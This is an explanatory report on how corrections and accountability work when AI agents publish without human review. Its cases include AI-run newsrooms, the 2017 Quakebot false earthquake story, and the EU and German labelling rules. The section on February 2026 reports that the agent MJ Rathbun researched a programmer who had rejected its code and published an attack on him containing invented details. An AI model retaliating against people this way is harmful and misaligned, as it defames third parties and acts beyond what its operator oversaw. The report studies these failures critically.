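# Corrections and accountability for AI agents that publish on their own

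## AI agents that publish, and how publishers answer for errors

An autonomous publishing agent is an AI system that decides what to write, writes it and publishes it without a person approving each item. Most combine a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with software that lets the model search the web, keep files and post to a site. They produce news, blog posts and research. Newspapers, scientific journals and courts have long had rules for handling human writers' published errors. Those rules assume that a person wrote the item or at least read it, which may not be true when an agent publishes it.

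Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, reports that Jindex.ai, a database of AI projects in journalism, has recorded about 30 news outlets built around AI agents. The amount of work people do varies widely among these outlets, which can be sorted by whether a person reads each item before it is published.

WAN-IFRA's *AI at work* (2026) describes trials at the European publisher Mediahuis in which agents draft stories, edit them and run factual and legal checks. According to Aspen Digital, no reporter works on these routine items, but a human editor reviews the output and makes the final call, so Mediahuis is not publishing autonomously. Neither is Montreal's *Journal Métro*, where the editor-in-chief, its only human hire, verifies every AI draft (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*). The Tucson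 Daily Brief in Arizona automatically publishes routine summaries of other sites' feeds but holds higher-stakes coverage for human review. At Redazione Zero, an Italian general news site, no person reads stories before they are published. Agents gather, select and write up the news, other AI systems can block a story, and the publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules. An agent can also publish outside a newsroom, on its own blog, as one called MJ Rathbun did in February 2026 when it posted an attack on a programmer.

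The same software can go from publishing with human review to publishing without it. In July 2014 the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, began issuing company earnings stories from Wordsmith, a program that fits financial figures into prepared phrases. People checked all of the first stories, AP's managing editor told Poynter (2014). About a year later most went out without an editor's review, according to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*. Wordsmith had very little latitude, though, because AP's editors had fixed in advance how big a gap between earnings and forecasts counted as large, and which words could describe it. They traced only two published errors to the program and blamed the rest on bad data. A language model composes freely, so it can produce a false sentence that no rule covers.

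The test also leaves out how carefully the person reads. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) found that one reporter, apparently making heavy use of AI, was producing more than 50 stories a day for the business site Quartz. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes per story, including writing. Earlier research cited in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that people assigned to check automated recommendations come to accept them without much scrutiny. A human approval step may therefore be weak evidence that what gets published is accurate.

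### Operator, developer and host

Up to three parties are involved when an agent publishes text. One is the operator, the person or organisation that starts the agent and can change or stop it. Operators write the agent's instructions, hold the passwords and can read any logs the software keeps. On their own sites, they can also edit or delete what the agent has published.

The developer is the company or project that made the model or the agent software. A developer that serves its model over the internet can monitor requests and close an operator's account, but one that has released a model for download cannot see what the copies write or recall them.

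The host is the platform or service on which the text appears. Hosts see the finished item and whatever the account holder told them at sign-up, but normally not the instructions or sources behind the item. They can label an item or take it down. Hosts also make mistakes. Facebook once deleted every story by the Kansas Reflector, a small news site, after labelling the site's series on Facebook's climate policies a cybersecurity threat, and then had to apologise. The communication scholar Mike Ananny recounts the episode in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Recursive press freedom as the capacity to control and learn from mistakes*.

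One of AP's errors shows how these powers are divided. In July 2015 Netflix split its stock seven for one. The figures from AP's data supplier did not reflect the split, so Wordsmith reported that the share price had fallen 71 percent. AP, the operator, corrected its story. But AP sells its stories to other outlets, and uncorrected versions stayed online at sites it did not control. Wordsmith's developer, Automated Insights, could have added a warning for implausible numbers, which the program lacked.

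The operator has most of the practical power. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents involving AI agents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends heavily on how it is deployed, not only on the model. The same model doing the same task can fail differently under different settings. Some of the incidents in which agents worked with little supervision harmed people who had never used the agent. The people a publishing agent writes about have usually never used it either.

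### How publishers answer for what they print

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability in a way that applies to both newspapers and machines. An actor is accountable to a forum, meaning a person or body that can judge it, if the forum can request information about what the actor did, discuss that information with the actor, and impose a sanction. Kun's example is Magna Carta, which allowed four of 25 elected barons to bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, and allowed the 25 to back the claim with force. Kun holds that an actor that cannot be sanctioned is not accountable, however fully it explains itself. The sanction is meant to improve later conduct.

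Publishing has no single forum with all of these powers in good working order. It has a collection of devices that grew up separately.

The simplest accountability device is a named publisher. A newspaper prints the name of its owner and usually of its editor, so readers know where to send complaints. Naming a publisher doesn't sanction anyone, but it lets those holding the publisher to account know whom to ask for information, and the other devices mostly depend on it. Editorial responsibility means that the named person or organisation answers for what is published, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), reviewing research on AI in journalism, treat editorial authority as a precondition for accountability. Some founders of agent-run outlets seem to agree. The founder of the American site RuntimeWire, for example, signs every story.

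A correction is a dated public notice that a published statement was wrong, with the right information. The publisher provides it without waiting for a forum to demand it, and the embarrassment is a mild sanction. Publishers issue corrections sparingly. Ananny cites a long line of research showing that they corrected only a small fraction of errors, and often did so because a reporter had some personal connection to the topic or the source. Online publishers also change stories without saying so, which leaves readers unable to tell whether a change fixes an error or reports a new development.

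When the problem goes beyond one statement, a publisher can issue a retraction, which is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on the whole item, with the reason. Scientific journals have the most formal practice. They normally leave the paper available with the notice attached, so that anyone who built on the work can find out what went wrong. The notice is also a serious sanction for a researcher, since it stays with the author's name for years. Removal means taking an item offline, with or without a notice in its place, and doing so without a notice destroys information that a forum would need.

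The right of reply gives someone who has been written about the chance to have a response published. It amounts to holding Kun's discussion in front of readers. France and Germany have put the right into law. In 1974 the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers, so whether an American newspaper prints a reply depends largely on its editor's goodwill.

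Press councils come closest to a complete forum for holding publishers to account. A press council, usually set up by the press, judges complaints under a code of conduct. It can ask an editor for an explanation, invite the complainant to respond to it and publish a ruling. Its sanctions are limited. Britain's Independent Press Standards Organisation can require a member to print a correction or the ruling, but it has no power over a publisher that never joined.

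A publisher cannot simply decline to take part in a libel suit. Libel is a published false statement that damages someone's reputation. A court can compel documents and testimony, hear both sides and order the publisher to pay. However, suits are slow and expensive. They also cover only statements that harm an identifiable person or organisation, so a false report of an earthquake would not normally qualify.

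A publisher can answer for an error only if it can find out what it did wrong. Discussions of press freedom usually focus on journalists and the law, but Ananny adds that a free press must be able to see its own actions, correct them and change the systems that produced them. Ananny calls this capacity "recursive press freedom" and argues that generative AI threatens it, because newsrooms come to depend on private models and datasets that they cannot inspect or alter. The evidence is a series of failures from the technology's first years. The news site CNET published financial advice with wrong calculations, and the newspaper chain Gannett ran sports reports with unfilled placeholders for team mascots.

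A list of failures cannot show that newsrooms using AI learn less than others do, and both of those publishers noticed the failures and paused. But the argument rests on a useful distinction between correcting a story and fixing whatever produced it. AP's editors could do both with Wordsmith because each bad phrase came from a rule that a programmer could rewrite. An editor who deletes a false sentence from a language model's draft may never learn why the model wrote it.

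### The 2017 earthquake alert

The *Los Angeles Times* ran into an early version of the problem with Quakebot, a program that turned alerts from the US Geological Survey (USGS) into short news stories. At first, a person published each story. Columbia Journalism Review's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake* (2014) describes how a tremor woke Quakebot's creator, Ken Schwencke, at 6:27 one morning, and the story was online at 6:30.

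On June 21, 2017, the USGS emailed a false alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake about ten miles from Santa Barbara, California. According to Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017), the Los Angeles Times automatically published a story and a tweet one minute later, at 4:52 p.m. Nobody in California had felt anything. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had accidentally triggered the alert while correcting the recorded location of an earthquake that struck Santa Barbara on June 29, 1925. The email gave the date as June 29, 2025.

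That date was eight years in the future, so few news organisations acted on the alert, the BBC reported in *California earthquake alarm sounded*. The USGS also warned that no seismologist had reviewed the report, according to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*. A single rule comparing the earthquake's date with the email's would have stopped Quakebot's story.

According to the notes reproduced in iMediaEthics' *No LA earthquake*, the newspaper added a note to its article at 4:55 p.m., three minutes after publication, saying that the report was erroneous. It added four more notes by late the next morning as the cause became clearer. It also deleted the tweet and posted a new one saying so. The USGS took about an hour to email a correction to its subscribers, and afterwards added a step in which a person confirms such alerts.

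It is unclear whether anyone read the story before it was published. A spokesperson told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication, but that is hard to reconcile with the one-minute gap or with the newspaper's own description of the tweet as automated. If an editor did review the story, they missed the 2025 date.

### What changes when the writer is an agent

Quakebot had one subject and one source, and its operator was a newspaper with a name and a newsroom. Agents are less constrained in all these respects, and they can also publish more. *AP boosts its automated earnings story output* (Roush, 2015) reports that automation raised AP's output of earnings stories tenfold, to more than 3,000 a quarter. AP's Philana Patterson said that the automated stories had far fewer errors than the old ones, though she declined to give Nieman Reports exact figures. With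 ten times as many stories, the error rate has to fall by 90 percent to keep the number of false stories level. The number of editors and press councils handling complaints does not grow with the output.

According to Nieman Reports, AP once aimed to have 130 words out within 15 to 20 minutes of an earnings release, and with Wordsmith it could send up to 500 words in as little as one minute. Machines can publish corrections just as fast if somebody notices the error. People across a whole region could tell that the earthquake reported in 2017 had not happened, but when an agent writes something false about a private person, that person may be the only reader who knows it is false.

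Thousands of operators can run copies of the same agent, all with the same weakness, whereas a careless reporter's habits stay with that reporter. Having one copy check another's work may not help, because both can make the same mistake. Redazione Zero gathers its news with models from two different companies, which gives it some protection. A developer can also fix a weakness for every operator who installs the new version, an advantage that human newsrooms lack.

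Anonymous operators are also hard to hold accountable. Kun warns of bots that pose as people and misrepresent who they are when questioned, and points out that running powerful AI no longer takes much conventional power. An operator can open a blog under an invented name in a few minutes. Someone injured by what it publishes then has no known person to write to or sue, and may have to start with the host.

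An agent also has no job to lose. The German magazine *Die Aktuelle* fired its editor-in-chief after printing a machine-made "interview" with the racing driver Michael Schumacher, but an operator can shut an agent down and start an identical one the same day. A sanction therefore has to reach a person or a company to have any force. Salmeri accepts this at Redazione Zero. Readers who challenge an article get an answer within 48 hours, according to Abu-Fadel, and Salmeri personally decides whether to correct or withdraw it. "The system writes, but it does not rule on its own conduct," he told the Reuters Institute. The site has published four corrections. The arrangement is voluntary, and it works because Salmeri gave his name.

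## Two failures from February 2026: an agent's attack on a programmer and a news site's false quotations

On February 11, 2026, the AI agent MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer. Two days later, the news site Ars Technica covered the attack and attributed to Shambaugh several sentences he had never written. AI produced both the attack and the false quotations. Ars Technica was a named publisher with an editor, but the agent's operator, unlike Salmeri, has never given a name.

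### The attack

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) puts its downloads at about 130 million a month. The project accepts code from anyone, and by early 2026 it was receiving a surge of poor contributions written with AI. Its maintainers had therefore begun to require that each contribution have a human behind it who could show that they understood it.

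MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave an AI model working unattended with its own accounts. On the evening of Tuesday, February 10, the agent began a long stretch of activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib and many other projects keep their code. It proposed a faster equivalent for a function that matplotlib's code called in three places, and reported a 36 percent speedup. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was meant for human contributors. He had found the possible improvement himself and written it up so that a beginner could practise on it, which took him longer than making the change would have.

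About 30 minutes later, the agent replied with a link to a new post on its blog, according to DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*. The post, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. It argued that Shambaugh had rejected the code out of insecurity, to "protect his little fiefdom". Shambaugh said the agent had also searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

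The agent described its methods in a second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). Under the heading "Counterattack", it recorded that it had written a "scathing blog post", published it and linked to it from the closed request. It had first looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and found that matplotlib had accepted a 25 percent speedup from him, which it took as proof of hypocrisy. One of the lessons it listed was "Research is weaponizable". The log contains no step in which the agent checked a claim about Shambaugh or showed anyone a draft. The maintainers later decided that the speedup the agent had proposed wasn't worth having because it depended too much on the machine.

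The agent then apologized in a separate post, whose web address carries the same date as the attack. In the copy preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), the agent calls its earlier response "personal and unfair" and acknowledges that the task was reserved for new human contributors. The apology was not a retraction and was barely a correction, because it doesn't identify any false statement in the attack, which stayed online. A separate apology also doesn't help readers who follow a link straight to the attack. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw across the internet sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is an informal count by the person attacked, but it is consistent with many readers having seen only the attack.

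### The operator's account

Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. Meanwhile, the agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about the results. The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack.

In the statement, which Shambaugh reproduces at length, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to blog frequently, because reading the blog was easier than getting messages from the agent. The operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported that somebody had commented on its code.

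The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". (One sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests a missing "not".) After the agent told the operator about the angry reactions, the operator replied, "you should act more professional".

The operator also published the agent's instruction file, SOUL.md, which OpenClaw uses to set an agent's personality. The file described MJ Rathbun as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" if it was right. Under "The Only Real Rule", the file prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, and allowed everything else. It did not instruct the agent to verify what it wrote about people or to ask before publishing.

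Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks known as jailbreaks, but this file contained none. But the file may differ from what the operator wrote. OpenClaw's standard file invites the agent to edit its own instructions, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech had appeared.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve its account as a public record. The agent then stopped its activity on GitHub.

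Before the operator came forward, the agent posted a comment in its own defence, which Shambaugh quotes. The agent wrote that a boss can warn or dismiss an employee, but an operator can do little to an agent except add a line to its instructions. It also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against reading much into the comment. The comment is wrong about what operators can do, since this operator could have deleted the attack, stopped the agent or required it to submit drafts for approval.

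### Was a person steering?

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. The agent already had a blog and the commands to post to it. The attack came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued at regular intervals day and night, and the agent researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have. Those posts have the dashes, bold type and headings typical of AI writing, while the operator's statement is rambling and has spelling mistakes. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone out to cause trouble. For this scenario, Shambaugh leaves open how much of the combative file the operator wrote and how much the agent added.

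Shambaugh puts the chance that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 percent. The operator is anonymous, could have made up the instruction file and could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. The operator may also have had a profit motive. Somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of when the story started spreading on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, though he suspects opportunists with no link to the operator.

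Shambaugh assigns the last 5 percent to the possibility that a person posing as an AI wrote the post by hand or prompted a chatbot for it. No agent was known to have attacked anyone like this before. Shambaugh also cites an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Most of the evidence for autonomy is really evidence against this last possibility. A person could not have typed for 59 hours without sleep, but could have told the agent to hit back in a few seconds. The prose style suggests that a model composed the text, but it doesn't show who asked for it. The main evidence for deciding between the first and second possibilities is the operator's word, and the operator had good reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh seems to accept some of this. He said in an interview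 for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026) that someone could have been steering the agent part of the time, though he still thought the operator's account was more likely than not.

Others were less sure that the agent had acted on its own. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, written before the operator came forward, said the information online could not show whether MJ Rathbun was acting autonomously or was a person pretending to be an AI. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a commentary with the same title as Shambaugh's post, Willison wrote that an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack unprompted, but that prompting one to do it would be trivial. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the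 prompt.

Two readers of Shambaugh's blog made more specific objections. One thought the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other posts, and suspected that an operator was role-playing through the agent and had taken the rejection personally. The other answered Shambaugh's point that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such attacks through their own websites. This reader argued that a person would have asked for an emotional post against discrimination rather than a smear, and that a chatbot might well write such a post.

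The operator's messages to the agent could settle the matter, but Shambaugh's only activity records came from GitHub. The operator rotated between model companies, so none of them would have a complete record either.

Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less than people suppose, since either way targeted harassment has become easy to produce and hard to trace. The answer does affect blame, because ordering an attack is worse than failing to prevent one, and a court might weigh the two differently. It matters much less in deciding who should have corrected the post, because in all three versions a person could have taken the attack down within minutes of learning about it. The operator had access to the blog and later posted the statement there.

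### The false quotations

Ars Technica, a technology news site owned by Condé Nast, published its story about the attack at 2:40 p.m. Eastern on Friday, February 13. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor, shared the byline. Nobody from Ars had contacted Shambaugh, and the story attributed to his blog several sentences that do not appear there, including a warning that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record".

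Shambaugh guessed that the authors had asked a chatbot to fetch quotations from his blog, which blocks AI systems, and that the chatbot had made some up. Edwards gave a different explanation, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026). He said he was ill with COVID and working from bed with a fever when an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact quotations refused to process the post, apparently because it discussed harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase, and quoted it as Shambaugh's words without checking the blog. He said that he and Orland had written the article themselves and that Orland had no part in the error.

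Ars removed the article at 4:22 p.m. on Friday, February 13, an hour and 42 minutes after publishing it, according to the retraction notice quoted in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026). 404 Media also reports that Ars pulled the story that day, and a reader of Shambaugh's blog copied out a message in which an Ars staff member told the site's forum that afternoon that the story was gone. TheWrap says the article came down two days after publication, but that is the date of the editor's note, which appeared on Sunday, February 15.

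For most of the time in between, the public had little information. In the message, the staff member mentioned possible breaches of content policy and said that an explanation would probably not come until Monday. When 404 Media tried the article's address on Sunday, it found only an error page. The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published his note shortly after 1 p.m. that day. He wrote that the article had contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", called this a serious failure of the site's standards, and apologised to readers and to Shambaugh. He added that a review of recent work had found no further problems.

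Shambaugh objected to a separate retraction notice that Ars issued for the article. As MediaPost reproduces it, the notice says that the story "did not meet our standards" and gives the times of publication and removal, but does not mention the fabricated quotations or the AI tool that produced them. MediaPost dates the notice to Friday, but it was probably not at the article's address by then if 404 Media found an error page there on Sunday. Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the full text and state the specific reason for the retraction. He argued that readers would otherwise assume the story of the attack was untrue, and said that some already had. Fisher's note answers his complaint for readers who find it, but the reason also needs to appear at the article's address, because people who follow an old link there are the most likely to be misled.

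Edwards publicly took full responsibility. On February 27 Ars Technica's creative director, Aurich Lawson, closed the comment thread, saying that Ars had finished its review and taken "appropriate internal steps". He promised readers a guide to how the site uses AI and declined to discuss personnel. By the next day Edwards's page on the site described him in the past tense. Harrison Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Ars had dismissed Edwards. Neither the site nor Condé Nast replied to questions about the dismissal.

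### Shambaugh's argument about reputation

| | MJ Rathbun | Ars Technica |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Shambaugh, through the agent's link | Shambaugh; Edwards says he asked for the story's removal once he realised |
| Who answered | The agent, then its anonymous operator six days after the attack | The reporter and the editor-in-chief, by name, within two days |
| What notice appeared | An apology in a separate post that identified no false statement | An editor's note giving the cause, and a retraction notice that did not |
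| What happened to the text | Stayed online after the apology | Removed after an hour and 42 minutes and not restored when Shambaugh asked |
| What sanction followed | None known for the operator; the agent stopped | Public criticism; the reporter lost his job |

Shambaugh sees the Ars affair as an example of the system working. The site admitted a serious breach because its credibility depends on not inventing quotations, and the readers who left more than 1,300 comments on its statement knew whom to blame and what for. He argues that journalism, hiring and the law all depend on being able to trace an act to a person whose reputation will suffer for it. This fails with an agent, because its owner can edit, copy or discard it, and nobody else may know who the owner is. Changing the agent's personality is no real punishment either because, as he told Weiss, it amounts to shutting the agent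 down and starting another.

Ars does reasonably well on Kun's test of information, discussion and sanction. The people involved told the public what had gone wrong, and there was a sanction. But it fell on one sick reporter, and Ars has said little about why nobody else checked the quotations against a public blog post. Techdirt points to the unrealistic output that sites like Ars expect of their writers and the poor pay they offer, and dismissing one reporter changes neither. The correction also depended on luck, because Shambaugh knew his own words, had a blog and was already in the news. Someone misquoted in an obscure story might have waited much longer for a reply.

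There was some accountability in the Rathbun case. The agent apologised, and the operator eventually answered questions and stopped it. But all of this was voluntary, and the public learned only what the operator chose to release. "Untraceable" is slightly too strong a word, since Shambaugh told Weiss that subpoenas to GitHub and then to an email provider might lead to a name. But he did not think the post was libellous, so he had little reason to seek them.

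Two cases also cannot show that agents make the difference. An anonymous human blogger could have written the same attack and been just as hard to find, while Salmeri answers by name for stories that no person read before publication. Much of Shambaugh's argument is therefore about anonymity. Agents do add volume, since one person with a hundred of them could attack thousands of people, but in this case that is still a prediction, because MJ Rathbun is known to have attacked only one person. Agents also let an operator truthfully say that they never read the post, a new excuse that is already in use.

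Shambaugh wants rules that would let people identify agents and trace them to their owners, and he wants platforms to be responsible for enforcing those rules. He does not seem to want every operator's name made public. He had found a few clues about where this agent's operator lived and what sort of person they were, but he kept the clues to himself to avoid starting a witch hunt.

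## Naming who answers for the agent and labelling what the machine did

An operator can make an agent traceable, as Shambaugh wants, in several ways. They differ mainly in who gets to learn the name.

The simplest way to show who answers for the agent is to print a person's name. Salmeri does this at Redazione Zero. Ryan Merket, RuntimeWire's founder, told Kahn that he signs every story because he has to answer for it. The named person may attract harassment and may answer for more text than one person could read. That exposure can make a publisher careful. Salmeri told Kahn that Redazione Zero's charter is strictest where his own responsibility is greatest. The site carries no crime or court reporting, gives no medical advice or dosages, and must never make a child identifiable.

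The person named as answering for an agent has to be real. The Dissent, a San Francisco news site that Dakota Carrasco runs in his spare time, credits its stories to invented reporters with personalities, such as Bex Connolly at city hall. The site tells readers that these reporters are agents and promises a record of which agents wrote and reviewed each story. Ingram, in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, argues that naming agents makes it easier to notice when one behaves differently from the rest. That helps whoever maintains the software but does little for someone with a complaint, since Bex Connolly cannot answer it. A reader who sees only the byline may also take her for a person, and the invented reporter at Acutus poses the same risk.

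A company can answer for an agent in place of a person. It remains when employees leave, and it can buy insurance and pay damages that would ruin an individual. But some American states let people form a company without publishing who owns it, and operators can abandon a company with no assets almost as easily as they can abandon an agent. A company's name is therefore most useful alongside the name of someone who runs it.

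An operator can also stay anonymous to the public while the host checks and keeps their identity, releasing it only when the law requires. This comes close to what Shambaugh asked for, and it would have given him a starting point for identifying the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun. The weakness is that hackers could steal the host's identity records. South Korea tried something similar with human commenters from 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from the company behind two popular South Korean sites, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. The judges saw no clear sign that it had reduced illegal posts.

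### Identifiers that travel with the agent

A host knows only its own account holders, but an agent may post to several sites. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes a more portable identifier for each instance of an AI system, meaning one running copy. People who deal with that instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, which might include its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. The paper compares this with aircraft, where an identifier picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other planes of the same type.

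*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes identity binding, which links an agent to a legally responsible person or company, from certification of the agent's behavior. Accountability for published text depends mostly on identity binding.

The operator of a publishing agent could prove who they are to an issuer, which might be the host, the model's developer or an independent registry. The issuer would link that identity to a secret cryptographic key held by the agent and publish a matching public key. The agent would sign each post with the secret key, and anyone could use the public key to check that this agent signed the post and that nobody has altered the text since. A person with a complaint would send it to the issuer, quoting the identifier. The issuer would forward it to the operator, so the complainant could get an answer without learning the operator's name.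 If a court ordered disclosure, the issuer would give the name to the court.

A signature shows which key signed the text, but not whether a model or a person wrote it or whether it is true. The larger problem is that an operator planning harassment would not sign up. Identifiers would do little unless hosts turned away agents without them, and a host cannot easily tell an unsigned agent from a human visitor. Chan and colleagues hoped that the people and companies dealing with agents would create demand for identifiers. They thought the case for identifiers was strongest where an AI system can have large effects, such as by making payments or contacting people.

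Existing systems only partly identify who answers for an agent. Under Web Bot Auth, a scheme that the internet company Cloudflare began promoting in 2025, an agent signs its requests to websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does this, so a website can confirm that a visit comes from OpenAI's service. The signature identifies the developer but not the operator, the customer who gave the instructions.

Moltbook, the social network for agents, tried to link agents to owners when it opened in January 2026. An owner claimed an agent by posting a code from their X account. In February the security company Wiz reported that outsiders could access the site's database, which listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners. The database also exposed the agents' access keys, so a stranger could have posted as any of them. Wiz also found that people could pose as agents and post. So although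 Moltbook had identifiers, a post there was weak evidence of who had written it.

### The case for anonymous speech

People have good reasons to publish without giving their names. The *Federalist Papers* argued for the US Constitution under the name "Publius". In 1995 the US Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out leaflets against a school tax without her name on them. Someone who uses an agent to criticise a repressive government or expose an employer may also need to hide. A rule that made every operator's name public would probably silence these people first, because they have the most to lose by obeying and a harasser can give a false name.

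The argument for anonymity is weaker when an agent chooses its own subjects. Anonymity protects speakers from retaliation for their views, and an operator who hasn't read a post is hardly expressing a view through it. An anonymous operator with a thousand accounts also reaches more people than an anonymous pamphleteer. But the line is blurry, because an operator may instruct an agent so closely that its posts are effectively the operator's own speech.

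The best compromise is probably to make the automation public and keep the operator's identity private. A label saying that an agent runs the account does little harm to an honest dissident. American courts already commonly ask a person suing an anonymous poster for some evidence before ordering the host to name the poster, and the same test could protect operators. The Korean breach is a reason to collect few names. Issuers could collect them only from operators whose agents publish in bulk or write about identifiable people, though nobody has settled how much publishing counts as bulk.

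### Two rules that require a person

Academic publishers had to decide early whether an AI tool could be an author, because some researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author within weeks of its release in November 2022. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said in February 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. They also cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright, since they have no legal standing.

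The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the research, help draft or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. A model can arguably do the first two, but nobody can hold it accountable for the paper.

The rule therefore depends on who answers for a paper, which may be different from who did most of the work. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that designed three psychology studies, collected data online from 288 people, analysed the results and wrote the manuscripts. A project took about 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, plus some $4,500 in payments to participants. The paper about the system has seven human authors, one of them listed as the contact, and they can reasonably vouch for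 it. Vouching for a manuscript the agents wrote would be harder, because someone would first have to work through an analysis that no person had carried out.

Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, required an AI system as first author and allowed people as co-authors. This credits the machine more honestly, but a person still has to deal with any paper that turns out to be wrong.

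Section 18 of Germany's State Media Treaty, the agreement among the German states that governs broadcasting and online media, also requires journalistic websites to name a responsible person and give an address. That person must live in Germany, have full legal capacity, be open to criminal prosecution without restriction, and not have lost the right to hold public office through a court ruling. Neither an agent nor a company can meet these conditions. If a site names several people, it must state which part each one answers for. The section does not require the named person to have read what the site publishes, so an arrangement like Salmeri's could satisfy it if the publisher lived in Germany.

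The same section deals with automated posts on social networks. If an account looks as though a person uses it, the account holder must label posts that a program created and sent automatically. The label must be easy to read and appear beside or before the post. The duty also covers messages that someone wrote in advance for a program to send, so it is not limited to AI. Section 93 makes the social networks responsible for making sure the labels appear. Neither rule applies to an agent's own blog.

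### The European Union's labelling duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to blogs. Its fourth paragraph requires a "deployer", roughly the operator, to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. Informing the public includes offering opinions as well as facts. Matters of public interest include politics, health, consumer protection, science and culture. A weather service's AI-written storm warning needs a label, but a fantasy novel does not, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. A post about a private person may not need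 a label either if its topic does not merit public debate.

The Act requires the operator to label the text. A host that only carries the text has no such duty, although the Commission encourages hosts to preserve labels. An operator outside the EU is covered if they foresee people using the text inside it. People who run an agent for purely personal, non-professional reasons are exempt, which could include many hobbyists.

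Developers have separate duties to mark AI output, including text, in a way that software can detect, and to design AI systems that tell people they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's guidelines add that an agent should disclose the person on whose behalf it acts. This would help anyone trying to find an operator, but the guidelines are not binding, and the Act itself requires only disclosure that the system is AI. The Commission also defines interaction as a two-way exchange. Under this reading, an agent that emails a source or replies to comments would have to identify the person it acts for, but an agent that only posts articles probably would not.

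### What counts as human review

An operator need not label a text if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Under the European Commission's fairly demanding standard for review, someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control means an editor has the authority in practice to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance. Correcting grammar does not count, and neither does a written policy, a check by another AI system or approval without engaging with the content. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exception lapses.

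Redazione Zero shows why both conditions matter. Salmeri publicly accepts responsibility, but only AI systems check the articles, so the articles need labels. Mediahuis could qualify for the exception if the editor who makes the final decision checks facts as well as prose. A site publishing at Quartz's pace seems less likely to qualify.

Some newsrooms may have policies looser than the exception. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) keeps journalists responsible for everything they publish, but allows chatbot answers that nobody reviews beforehand, provided the tools have safeguards and the editorial team monitors them regularly. Such monitoring is sensible, but it would not remove the need for a label on published text about public affairs.

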